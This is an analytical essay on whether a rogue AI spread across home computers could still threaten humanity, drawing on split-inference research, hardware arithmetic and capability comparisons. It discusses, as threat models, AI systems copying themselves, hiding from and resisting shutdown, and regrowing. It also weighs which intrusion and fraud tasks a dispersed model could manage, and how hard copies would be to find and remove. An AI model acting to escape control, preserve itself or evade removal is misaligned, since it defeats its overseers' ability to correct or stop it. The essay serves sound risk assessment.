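# Whether an AI spread across scattered consumer hardware would still be dangerous

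## The claim, the reply and what it takes to run an AI

In writing on AI safety, a rogue AI is one that operates outside the control of the people who built or deployed it. The most capable systems run in data centres, buildings full of specialised servers, and most accounts of a rogue AI begin there. A dispersed AI would instead run on many separately owned machines, such as home computers, connected only by the ordinary internet. Could a dispersed AI still threaten humanity, or would it lose the abilities that made it a threat when it left the data centre?

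The question arises because dispersal protects an AI from shutdown. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, note that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, while one that had spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to stop. Even finding the machines could be effectively impossible. The disagreement is about what an AI gives up by dispersing.

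### The two positions

The claim that dispersal disarms an AI has four steps:

1. To threaten humanity as a whole, an AI needs great skill, the speed to act before people can respond, and many copies working at once.
2. That combination requires data-centre hardware.
3. A dispersed AI has only consumer hardware, the computers and graphics cards that shops sell to households, and slow links between the machines.
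4. So an AI that disperses gives up what made it dangerous.

People who reject this conclusion often grant that a newly dispersed AI would be weak. Their reply concerns what happens later:

1. Persistence, the survival of at least one copy despite efforts to remove them all, needs little hardware.
2. Defenders can rarely be sure that they have found every copy.
3. Conditions change. Hardware gets cheaper, AI methods get more efficient, and stronger models appear.
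4. So a surviving copy can regrow, recovering the numbers, speed or skill that it lost.

Some versions of the reply are stronger than others. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a Palisade Research report on models that copy themselves, warns of a growing population of agents with "no single off switch". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a replicating system could become more capable while hiding and resisting shutdown. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources before doing anything overtly hostile.

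The premise about defenders' uncertainty has good support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiably deleting a trained model an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies across many chips, along with numerous saved checkpoints. The step from survival to regrowth is weaker. A copy on a forgotten machine becomes more dangerous only if something changes, and defenders can buy cheaper hardware too. One can also accept both arguments and think that dispersal would disarm an AI this year but leave a problem ten years later.

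### Running a model

Much of the claim rests on a premise about hardware, which depends on what an AI physically is. A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts numbers as part of the model if they change while developers build it, usually stay fixed after deployment, and are necessary for the system to work at all. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model produces one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text about as long as a short word, and each token requires a new pass of calculation through the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

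Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more hardware than running it (inference). Barnett says training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculation), while the trained model runs on a single cluster of only a few. So one copy needs some expensive equipment in one room, but training the model or running a great many copies takes a data centre. In practice a small number of cloud providers worldwide handle frontier reasoning, according to Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) in *Signals in the Noise*.

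Whether a given machine can run a given model is mostly a matter of memory. For good speed the weights should sit in the graphics card's own fast memory, and the space they take is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter,

where a byte is eight bits. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) works the sum for GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion parameters. Developers typically distribute weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. So GLM-5.1 needs about 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1.5 terabytes, before counting the extra memory that any model uses while running. Gaming cards commonly have between 8 and 24 gigabytes, and a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.

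Quantization narrows the gap by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits GLM-5.1 shrinks to about 377 gigabytes, which would still fill sixteen 24-gigabyte cards. Smaller models can fit on a single cheap card. The 7-billion-parameter coding model used as an example in *How Small is Enough?* (2025) is too big for one at 16 bits, where it takes about 14 gigabytes, but fits comfortably at 4 bits, where it takes 3.5. A quantized model is smaller and faster, but its output often looks worse, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

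Quantization can't produce the same saving in storage twice. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a download that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) listed at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the file is already heavily quantized. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion parameters as active for any one token. This design reduces the calculation but not the storage, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be within reach. Holding K3 in graphics memory would take 65 cards of 24 gigabytes. Some software keeps the experts in a computer's main memory instead, which is larger but slower.

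These sizes describe current models, and Steven Byrnes thinks they are a poor guide to what is possible. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 card, could run a human-level AI at human speed after a few years of work on making the algorithm efficient. He estimates that the brain's synapses handle at most about 10^14 spikes a second, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 calculations a second that the RTX 4090 performs. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison is misleading because GPUs and neurons run neural circuits so differently. If Byrnes is right, the premise about data-centre hardware holds for today's algorithms but will eventually stop being true. However, the algorithm he has in mind is still hypothetical, and it is hard to see what measurement could test his estimate before it exists.

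### Three kinds of dispersal

Arguments about dispersed AI often slide between three arrangements that behave very differently.

One is split inference, in which each machine holds some of a single large model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and passes its results to the next machine. The model keeps all its skill, but each token has to pass through every machine in turn, so internet delays add up. The Petals project has measured how slow the result is. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes the most alarming version, a military hacking agent that keeps redundant copies of its pieces on machines all over the world and replaces any that defenders remove, though inference over such a network, in the paper's words, "poses nontrivial challenges".

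It also argues that defenders could never be certain of success until they had found every fragment. That is too strong for a split model, because a fragment cannot produce a single token by itself. Suppose that K3 were split into 65 pieces, each stored on ten home computers, for 650 machines in all, and that defenders disabled half of the machines at random in one sweep. The chance that every piece survived on at least one machine would be about 94%. If they disabled 80%, it would be about 1 in 1,600. If each of the 650 machines instead held a complete small model, the same 80% sweep would leave about 130 of them working. In either case, the defenders would have to disable machines faster than the AI could be reseeded onto others.

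The second arrangement is a population of complete small models. Each machine runs its own copy at full speed and needs nothing from the others, so losing one doesn't affect the rest. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a similar possibility, that an escaped AI could run "much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers". Palisade's report cites a threshold from the research institute Epoch AI of 40 billion parameters for what a current top consumer graphics card can handle, which is 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Models of that size are less skilled than frontier models, which they trail by some months.

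Finally, weights can be stored without being run. Stored weights need no graphics card, but they do nothing until a person or a program loads them onto adequate hardware. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *You can't just unplug superintelligence* compares AI models to computer viruses, which have outlived every attempt to stamp them out, and notes that copies of open models appear on file-sharing networks as soon as the models are released. A commenter replies that a virus takes up a few megabytes at most, while the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, takes 400 gigabytes, too much to hide the way viruses do. The commenter is right about secretly infecting millions of laptops, since K3 would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection and would not fit on most laptops. A few dozen copies could still be kept in well-chosen places, because an ordinary external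 drive holds the file. People already make such copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, with no AI involved.

The virus comparison thus borrows the spread of small running programs and the durability of large idle files, and no single arrangement has both.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

A detailed source for the premise that AIs would need large numbers to be dangerous is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky sets superintelligence aside and supposes that AIs have roughly human abilities and, for whatever reason, coordinate against humanity. He argues that they could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources.

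Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The computation used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could use the same computers to run some 300 million copies for a year, which he puts at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then multiply by earning money, renting more hardware and researching cheaper ways to run themselves. He answers the objection that people would unplug the servers by arguing that a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to operate, a "headquarters", by recruiting human allies to rent property or by faking normal work on a company's own machines.

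Dispersal would weaken Karnofsky's argument most by reducing the number of copies the AI starts with. His 300 million copies run on the cluster that trained the AI, which an AI scattered over home computers would not have. On his assumption about how much computation each copy needs, an RTX 4090 could run a little less than one copy. Matching his figure would therefore take more than 350 million such cards, working day and night without their owners noticing. A million captured gaming PCs with that card would run about 830,000 copies, under 0.3% of his figure. That would still be a large skilled workforce, but it would not rival the human population. Even this estimate is generous, because it counts computation and ignores memory. The AI would also grow more slowly, because this much smaller workforce would have to earn the money for new hardware.

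Other parts of his case still apply to a dispersed AI. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could coordinate by something as simple as email, which works from anywhere. He also argues at some length that they could become secure from shutdown, which a dispersed AI already is. He then considers a world in which people deliberately run few human-level AIs. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because with so much computing power for rent, one AI with a few copies and a few human allies could earn enough to grow to a huge population. This is the most concrete version of the reply's regrowth step. It would also bring the AI back into data centres, where authorities can at least look for it, although Karnofsky expects the operation to resemble a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance.

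### Absolute and relative thresholds

Both positions leave open what level of ability counts as dangerous. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of skill, whatever abilities anyone else has. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model is absolute and covers models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to build such a model, or could be modified to do either. A relative threshold rises as defenders and rival AIs improve, so the AI has to keep pace with them. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* argues that a lone superintelligence facing only people could probably bide its time and find a plan, but that the outcome is much less clear if other capable AIs are around to oppose it. Karnofsky's test combines the two kinds of threshold, fixing skill at the human level but measuring the number of AIs against the human population.

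Waiting helps a dispersed AI only if the threshold is absolute. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest of these rates, home computers would eventually be able to meet a fixed threshold that only data centres can meet today. A relative threshold does not get easier to meet in this way, because better methods help the owners of data centres at least as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which is about competition between AI companies, judges that borrowing other people's advances probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and a dispersed AI would probably be short by more than that.

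Regrowth can also happen by replacement. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, self-copying AIs reach about 100,000 instances by November 2026. A stronger stolen model then leaks, displaces most of them and grows to about a million. Because the original AIs are replaced rather than catching up themselves, this helps a dispersed population only as long as better weights keep leaking.

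Evidence therefore counts differently depending on the threshold. The lag between home-sized models and the frontier is only a delay if the threshold is absolute, but a lasting handicap if it is relative and keeps rising. Palisade's experiment measures whether models can copy themselves to new machines, so it bears mainly on an absolute threshold. The 2024 dispute over whether escaped agents could keep up with AI companies is entirely about a relative one. The Conficker and Emotet malware cases are useful because they involved real defenders who kept adapting, which no laboratory test reproduces.

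## Petals: one large model split across home computers

Researchers have already built split-inference systems for harmless purposes. The best known is Petals, free software from 2022 that lets people without expensive hardware pool their graphics cards to run a large model together.

### How Petals runs a model

Most language models are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of identically built layers called blocks. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, has 70 of them. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, divide the work between clients, the computers of people who want text, and servers, the machines that hold the blocks. The client keeps only the small layers at either end of the model, which for BLOOM contain less than 3% of the weights. Generating text then goes as follows:

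1. Each server loads a run of consecutive blocks, as many as its graphics memory can hold, and lists them in a directory that all the machines maintain jointly.
2. The client measures its delay to the servers and picks a chain of them that covers every block in the least time.
3. The client converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the first server, which runs its blocks on the list. The result then passes through the rest of the chain.
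4. The client uses the last server's output to choose the next token, and the cycle starts again.

Very little data travels between the machines. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens at every step, but each server stores its own intermediate results for them in an attention cache, so only the newest token's list of numbers has to move. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 12,288 numbers per token at two bytes each, that is about 25 kilobytes. Petals halves this by sending each number with fewer bits.

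When a server drops out, its cache is lost. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues solved this in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) by having the client keep a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. The client finds another server that holds the same blocks and resends the saved inputs, which the replacement uses to rebuild the cache. The other servers in the chain keep their caches. If no other server holds the missing blocks, the remaining servers switch blocks to cover them.

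Petals' developers tested how it handles failures on a smaller, 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, split among four graphics cards in one computer. When they made 1% of transfers fail at random, the ordinary method of restarting from scratch could not generate 1,024 tokens within an hour. Petals generated 2.17 tokens per second, compared with 10.7 when there were no failures.

### Speeds in 2022 and 2023

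At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM needs 352 gigabytes of memory, which takes 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each. Storing the weights at 8 bits cut that to 22 cards with almost no loss of quality, and so halved the number of trips across the network. The most realistic test used 14 servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America, four of them behind firewalls. Petals generated 0.83 tokens per second in that test, which is slower than most people read. Offloading, the alternative at the time, loads the layers in turn from the computer's main memory onto one graphics card, and could reach at most 0.18 tokens per second in theory.

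The 2023 tests added Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, on three 16-gigabyte cards. It ran at 2.29 tokens per second when the connections were nearly instant, and at 1.57 with an added round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of a long internet connection. In a harder test, ten RTX 3090 gaming cards ran BLOOM together over 100-megabit connections with the same delay, and ten people generating text at once each got 0.34 tokens per second.

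These numbers and models are now out of date, but the pattern still holds that network delay slows the model more than reduced bandwidth (the data a connection carries per second). On three servers, cutting the bandwidth to a tenth lowered BLOOM's speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Adding the 100-millisecond delay lowered it to 1.23.

### Time per token

Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, worked out a formula for this and checked it against experiments on Petals. Each server in the chain adds its network delay plus the time it needs for its own blocks. If the machines are alike, this comes to

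time per token ≈ number of machines × (network delay + computing time per machine).

The network delay per server is a full round trip if the client relays every result, as in their model, but only the one-way delay, about half as much, if the servers pass results directly to one another. The Petals measurements fall between the two. In a test with twelve servers, an extra 100 milliseconds of round-trip delay increased the time per token from 0.81 to 1.75 seconds, an increase of 79 milliseconds per server.

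A much larger model, with 10 terabytes of weights, would need 313 home computers if each could hold 32 gigabytes, as the best gaming cards can. If each hop took 50 milliseconds one way, each token would take about 16 seconds, not counting computing time. On the same assumptions, a 119-gigabyte model would fit on four machines and take 0.2 seconds per token. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, but 10 terabytes is a reasonable assumption for a big frontier model.

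| Weights | Machines of 32 GB | Network delay per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB | 4 | 0.2 s | 3 minutes |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 49 | 2.5 s | 41 minutes |
| 10 TB | 313 | 16 s | 4.3 hours |

With 8-gigabyte cards, the 10-terabyte model would need 1,250 machines and more than a minute per token.

Sun and colleagues cut inference times by 60 to 80% compared with Petals through better scheduling of which server holds which blocks and which route each request takes. But any schedule still needs enough machines to hold the weights, and with 313 machines, the delay of the hops alone accounts for the 16 seconds.

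Speculative decoding can reduce the delay by getting more than one token out of each trip. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related method, which draws its guesses from the large model's own intermediate output, on a link with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. Speed rose only from about 8 tokens per second to between 8 and 9, because each trip yielded just 1.2 to 1.6 tokens on average. A gain of that size would bring the 10-terabyte model down to perhaps 10 seconds per token. Even eight accepted tokens per trip, which is optimistic, would leave it at about 2 seconds per token. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) finds its own version most useful with three to eight machines.

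### Short chains and local links

Designers of recent systems have therefore tried to keep chains short. Parallax (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), built for pools of volunteers' graphics cards, favours the layout with the fewest stages and keeps each chain within one region where it can. In a test on seven gaming cards running Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, it completed 0.40 requests per second under heavy load, against 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. However, the cards were in separate data centres only about 10 milliseconds apart, so this is a best case for home computers.

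Speeds reported by different research groups are hard to compare directly. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), for example, leaves Petals and Parallax out of its benchmarks because those systems run on different hardware.

Within one home or office the delay drops to a few milliseconds or less, so splitting a model between machines slows it much less. In *Import AI 432*, Jack Clark describes a test by Exo Labs, which makes software that joins household computers into one system. The test linked a Mac Studio desktop to a DGX Spark, a small AI computer made by Nvidia. The Spark processed the prompt and the Mac generated the answer, each doing the part it was better at. The pair took 1.47 seconds to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens, then generated 32 tokens in 0.85 seconds, or about 38 per second. The whole job ran 2.8 times as fast as on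 the Mac alone. But the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which either machine could run by itself, so the test is weak evidence about very large models.

In the *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report*, a hobbyist on Nvidia's forum describes running the company's large open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on eight Sparks connected by very fast network cables. This setup splits every layer across all the machines, which requires constant traffic between them and would be unworkable over the internet. One of the eight shut down without warning during a run, and the owner had to switch it back on by hand. Local clusters like this are much faster than anything like Petals, but they lose the protection of dispersal because defenders have only one location to find.

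### Total output

A chain that is slow for one task can still do a lot of work in total. While one machine handles a token from one task, the others can handle tokens from other tasks, as on an assembly line. The limit on total output is then the narrowest connection:

maximum tokens per second = upload speed of the slowest link ÷ bytes sent per token.

Suppose the 10-terabyte model sends 32,768 bytes per token and the slowest machine uploads 2.5 megabytes per second. That allows at most about 76 tokens per second across all tasks combined. Keeping the chain full would take about 1,200 tasks at once, each getting a new token every 16 seconds.

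Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. Their system, BloomBee, extends Petals by dividing the tasks into small groups, so that a card can compute one group while the results of another are in transit, and by compressing the data it sends. They ran LLaMA-30B, a model of about 30 billion parameters, on one data-centre card in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second over 32 texts at once, compared with 89 for Petals. That is a good result for real internet links, but each text grew by only 3.4 tokens per second.

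BloomBee was also tested on three cards with the connections slowed to 20 megabits per second, where it reached 67 tokens per second. That speed equals the 2.5 megabytes per second in the example and is the bottom of the paper's 20 to 500 megabit range for home connections. The formula gives LLaMA-30B a ceiling of about 190 tokens per second on such a link without compression, so BloomBee reached roughly a third of it. At the same ratio, the 10-terabyte model might get 25 tokens per second rather than 76.

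Speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead, works badly when a model is split across home computers, because every guessed token adds to the data that each machine must upload. Chen and colleagues found that at 250 megabits per second, their version slowed LLaMA-30B from 95 to 75 tokens per second. BloomBee switches the technique off on slow links. Speculative decoding shortens the delay for one task but uses up the bandwidth that lets many tasks run side by side.

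Memory is also a constraint, because every task in progress needs its own attention cache. Borzunov and colleagues put the cache at 9.6 gigabytes for one text of 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3. At that rate, 1,200 tasks would need 11.5 terabytes, more than the weights. Newer models keep much smaller caches, but these would still take up some of the 313 machines' memory, so the system would need more machines and have a longer delay.

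A commenter in an online discussion of escaped AI agents made a more favourable estimate. The commenter assumed a 10-terabyte mixture-of-experts model that uses a quarter of its weights for each token, split across twenty servers with eight H100 data-centre GPUs each. The servers exchange data at 1 gigabyte per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre's internet connection. The formula gives a limit of about 30,000 tokens per second, which the commenter halved to be realistic, leaving the GPUs 20 to 25% busy. The commenter called the calculation hasty and warned that a patchier connection, or a model that uses fewer of its weights at a time, could make the limit much lower.

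The estimate is plausible for someone renting servers in several places, but home computers would do far worse. An upload speed of 2.5 megabytes per second is 400 times slower than the commenter's link. On the same assumptions about the model, each of the 313 home machines would do about 1.2 trillion calculations per second at the ceiling of 76 tokens per second. A top gaming card can do roughly 100 trillion, so it would use about 1% of its capacity. The delay would also be longer, because each home machine holds less of the model and more machines are needed. With 50 milliseconds between machines, each token would take 16 seconds on the home computers, compared with 1 second on twenty servers.

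### Machines that drop out

A chain works only if every piece of the model is available. If each machine is up for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, then

chance that all n machines are up = pⁿ.

If four machines fail independently and each is up 99% of the time, all four are up at once 96% of the time. For 313 machines, the figure is about 4%. An AI split across 313 machines with only one copy of each piece would be down almost all the time, even on machines more reliable than most home computers.

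Keeping spare copies fixes this but requires more machines. With k copies of each piece, a piece is missing only when all its copies are down at once, so the chance that every piece is available becomes (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ. If each machine is up 99% of the time, three copies give an availability of 99.97%, using 939 machines instead of 313. The spares can serve other tasks while everything is working.

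But home computers are rarely on 99% of the time. If each is up 90% of the time, three copies of each piece give only a 73% chance that every piece is available, and it takes five copies, or 1,565 machines, to get above 99%. If people switch their computers off half the time, it takes about fifteen copies and 4,695 machines. The formula also assumes that the machines fail independently, but people in one country turn their computers off at about the same time of night, and a single antivirus update could remove many machines from the network at once. Spreading each piece's copies over several time zones would help with the nightly shutdowns but not with the antivirus update.

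Availability also doesn't account for interruptions. If each machine in a chain of 313 drops out once a day, one drops out every 4.6 minutes on average, and a task generates about 17 tokens in that time. Under the Petals method, the client must then resend its saved inputs to the replacement machine. For a text of 10,000 tokens, this means uploading 328 megabytes, which takes more than two minutes. The same must be done for every other task that was using the lost machine. If no other machine holds the same weights, the replacement must first download 32 gigabytes of them, which takes 43 minutes even at 100 megabits per second.

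A larger network may be easier for defenders to get inside. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues pointed out that servers holding the first blocks can reconstruct the text a client sends them, and that a malicious server can return false results. They suggested that people with sensitive data use only servers they trust. A dispersed AI running on captured home computers could hardly do the same, because investigators may control some of those machines. Clients also need the shared directory to find servers, so an investigator inside the network could probably use it to find the servers too. Encryption and checks between duplicate servers might reduce these risks, but would require more computing or traffic.

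### Dangerous tasks that can wait

On these figures, the 10-terabyte model could produce about 5,500 tokens a day for any one task and up to 6.6 million across all its tasks. How much it could accomplish depends on how far a job can be split into parts that run in parallel.

Ordinary users of dispersed inference already choose work that tolerates delay. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for offline jobs, such as processing large collections of documents. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) announced a system for consumer graphics cards and connections with delays of 100 milliseconds, which the company then used to generate data in bulk. The company accepts the delay because no item has to wait for the one before it.

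Some harmful work also divides into thousands of separate pieces, such as searching many programs for security flaws, sorting through stolen documents and writing fraudulent messages in bulk. A criminal might not mind if each piece took days. Reading also takes less time per token than writing, because the machines can process a document's tokens together, whereas each new token of an answer depends on the one before it. So a split model would be best suited to jobs with a lot to read and a short answer to write.

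Slow generation most affects tasks in which each step depends on the last. Breaking into a network usually means trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. If an agent needed to generate 100,000 tokens in sequence to do this, the 10-terabyte chain would take 18 days, while the 119-gigabyte model on four machines would take under six hours. Defenders who noticed the intrusion would have more than two weeks to respond to the larger model, and running 1,200 such attempts at once wouldn't make any of them faster. Speed matters less for long-term planning, particularly for an AI that is prepared to wait for years.

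An AI could also combine the two approaches, using small models on single machines for routine work and sending only the hardest questions to the large split model. The 10-terabyte chain would take a little over two hours to produce a 500-token answer. That would be acceptable for choosing between plans, but too slow during an intrusion that people were already trying to stop.

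## Models that fit on one gaming computer

A dispersed AI could avoid the delays of splitting one model across computers by running complete small models, though these are less skilled. Small models can already act on their own to some extent. In Palisade's experiment, one with 27 billion parameters copied itself to new machines.

### Epoch AI's 2025 comparison

In 2025 Epoch AI compared models that run on one gaming card with the best models of any size. It first calculated how large a model the best gaming card could hold entirely in its own memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for the attention cache of an 8,000-token text and about 2 gigabytes for other software, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each (typical of 4-bit quantization). For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, it set the limit at 28 billion.

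These limits are too high for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 16 gigabytes of cache. By the same calculation, only about 25 billion parameters would then fit on the RTX 5090, although some newer models keep smaller caches.

The researchers then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models over time and another to the scores of the best models overall, and measured the gap between the lines in months. Small models lagged by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the average lag was 12.4 months. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74%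 in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, because voters there write their own questions, which developers cannot easily prepare a model for. But voters also reward style, so the longer lag is only weak evidence of tuning.

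### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI now also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The table lists the highest-scoring model within Epoch's size limits and the highest-scoring model of any size at the end of each month, using data Epoch collected on 1 September 2026.

| Month | Best home-size model | Score | Best model of any size | Score | Gap |
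|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 7.6 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 131.0 | o1 | 142.7 | 11.6 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 136.8 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 13.2 |
| April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 16.7 |

The gap in points has more than doubled, although each score is uncertain by several points. The lag in time has not grown in the same way. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led the index a little over a year earlier. The gap can widen while the lag stays about the same because the best models now improve faster. Epoch estimates that they have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

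Larger open-weight models trail the frontier by less. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after the first closed model passed that level, but it would fill the memory of 65 gaming cards. The blogger datamager, who built a separate index from many benchmarks, found that the best open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5.

In August 2026 Alibaba released a stronger home-size model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which Epoch's data do not include. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, scored it at 303 points in November in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The leader in that size class, Nanbeige4.3-33B, had 306, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April, had 254. The company's older Intelligence Index also covers larger models. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison,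 2026) noted that the model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. It was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

On this index, a home-size model has roughly caught up with the frontier of early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the June version of the index and found that the first closed model to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the index in August, which raised scores by up to 2.7 points, so Qwen's 52 may be a few points below what GPT-5.4 would get on the new version. With that allowance, the lag is about five months. Epoch's index is much less favourable to home-size models. The best one it covers scores ten points below Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. Part of the difference is that Epoch's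 data stop short of Qwen 3.8, and tuning to the tests may explain some of the rest.

The best evidence on which tasks small models have caught up on comes from a comparison of two earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared Qwen 3.5 27B with GPT-5 at its medium setting, and both scored 42 overall. The small model led 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It was far behind on a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. Alibaba's own 397-billion-parameter model scored −30 on the same test. A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts, and Artificial Analysis found that longer reasoning does not make up for this. An AI with an internet connection could look up many of the facts it lacked, but it would have to know what to search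 for.

Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder set of tests, on which the same model scores only 20 points (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*).

### Speed on home computers

Several people have published speeds for small models on their own machines. Intelligibberish (2026), a small website that ranks open models, gives figures for gaming cards, as does its *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 9* (2026). The software company Quesma tested an Apple laptop, as did Pesce in *How Fast is 'Fast Enough'?*.

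| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | RTX 4090 | 100–120 | Intelligibberish |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 16-gigabyte card | 47–51 | Intelligibberish |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | RTX 4090 | 35 | Intelligibberish |
| Gemma 4 31B | RTX 3090 | 30–34 | Intelligibberish |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | MacBook with M5 Max | 17–32 | Quesma |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | MacBook with M2 Max | 11–13 | Pesce |

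Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is fastest because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. Qwen 3.8 27B has as many parameters as Qwen 3.5 27B, so it should also produce about 35 tokens per second on an RTX 4090. That is hundreds of times faster than the 10-terabyte split model, which needs about 16 seconds for each token.

Quantization seems to reduce performance only slightly. A user of Nvidia's forum tested a 4-bit version of the model, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*. It scored 82.9% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and the original scored 83.5%. But MMLU is old and fairly easy, so it might not show losses on harder work.

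A model that generates tokens quickly can still be slow to answer if it generates many of them. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, found that the model reasons at great length unless the user changes its settings. Artificial Analysis reports 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second on hosted services, or about 110,000 tokens per task. An RTX 4090 at 35 tokens per second would need 53 minutes, and Pesce's laptop about two and a half hours. According to Pedal Assist Coding, a blog about programming with AI, the model took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on some work, though the results were good.

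Practical use has been more modest than the benchmark scores suggest. Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home. He had used the earlier Qwen 3.6 27B almost daily for six weeks, but for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining software (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What a constant lag allows

If the lag stays constant, then

date home models reach a level = date the frontier reached it + lag.

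Home models would then eventually reach any fixed level of capability, but they would always trail the frontier. If a future frontier model could cause a catastrophe by itself, an equally capable model would run on a gaming card perhaps five months to a year later. Defenders would have that long to prepare with the frontier model, for example by using it to find and fix security flaws.

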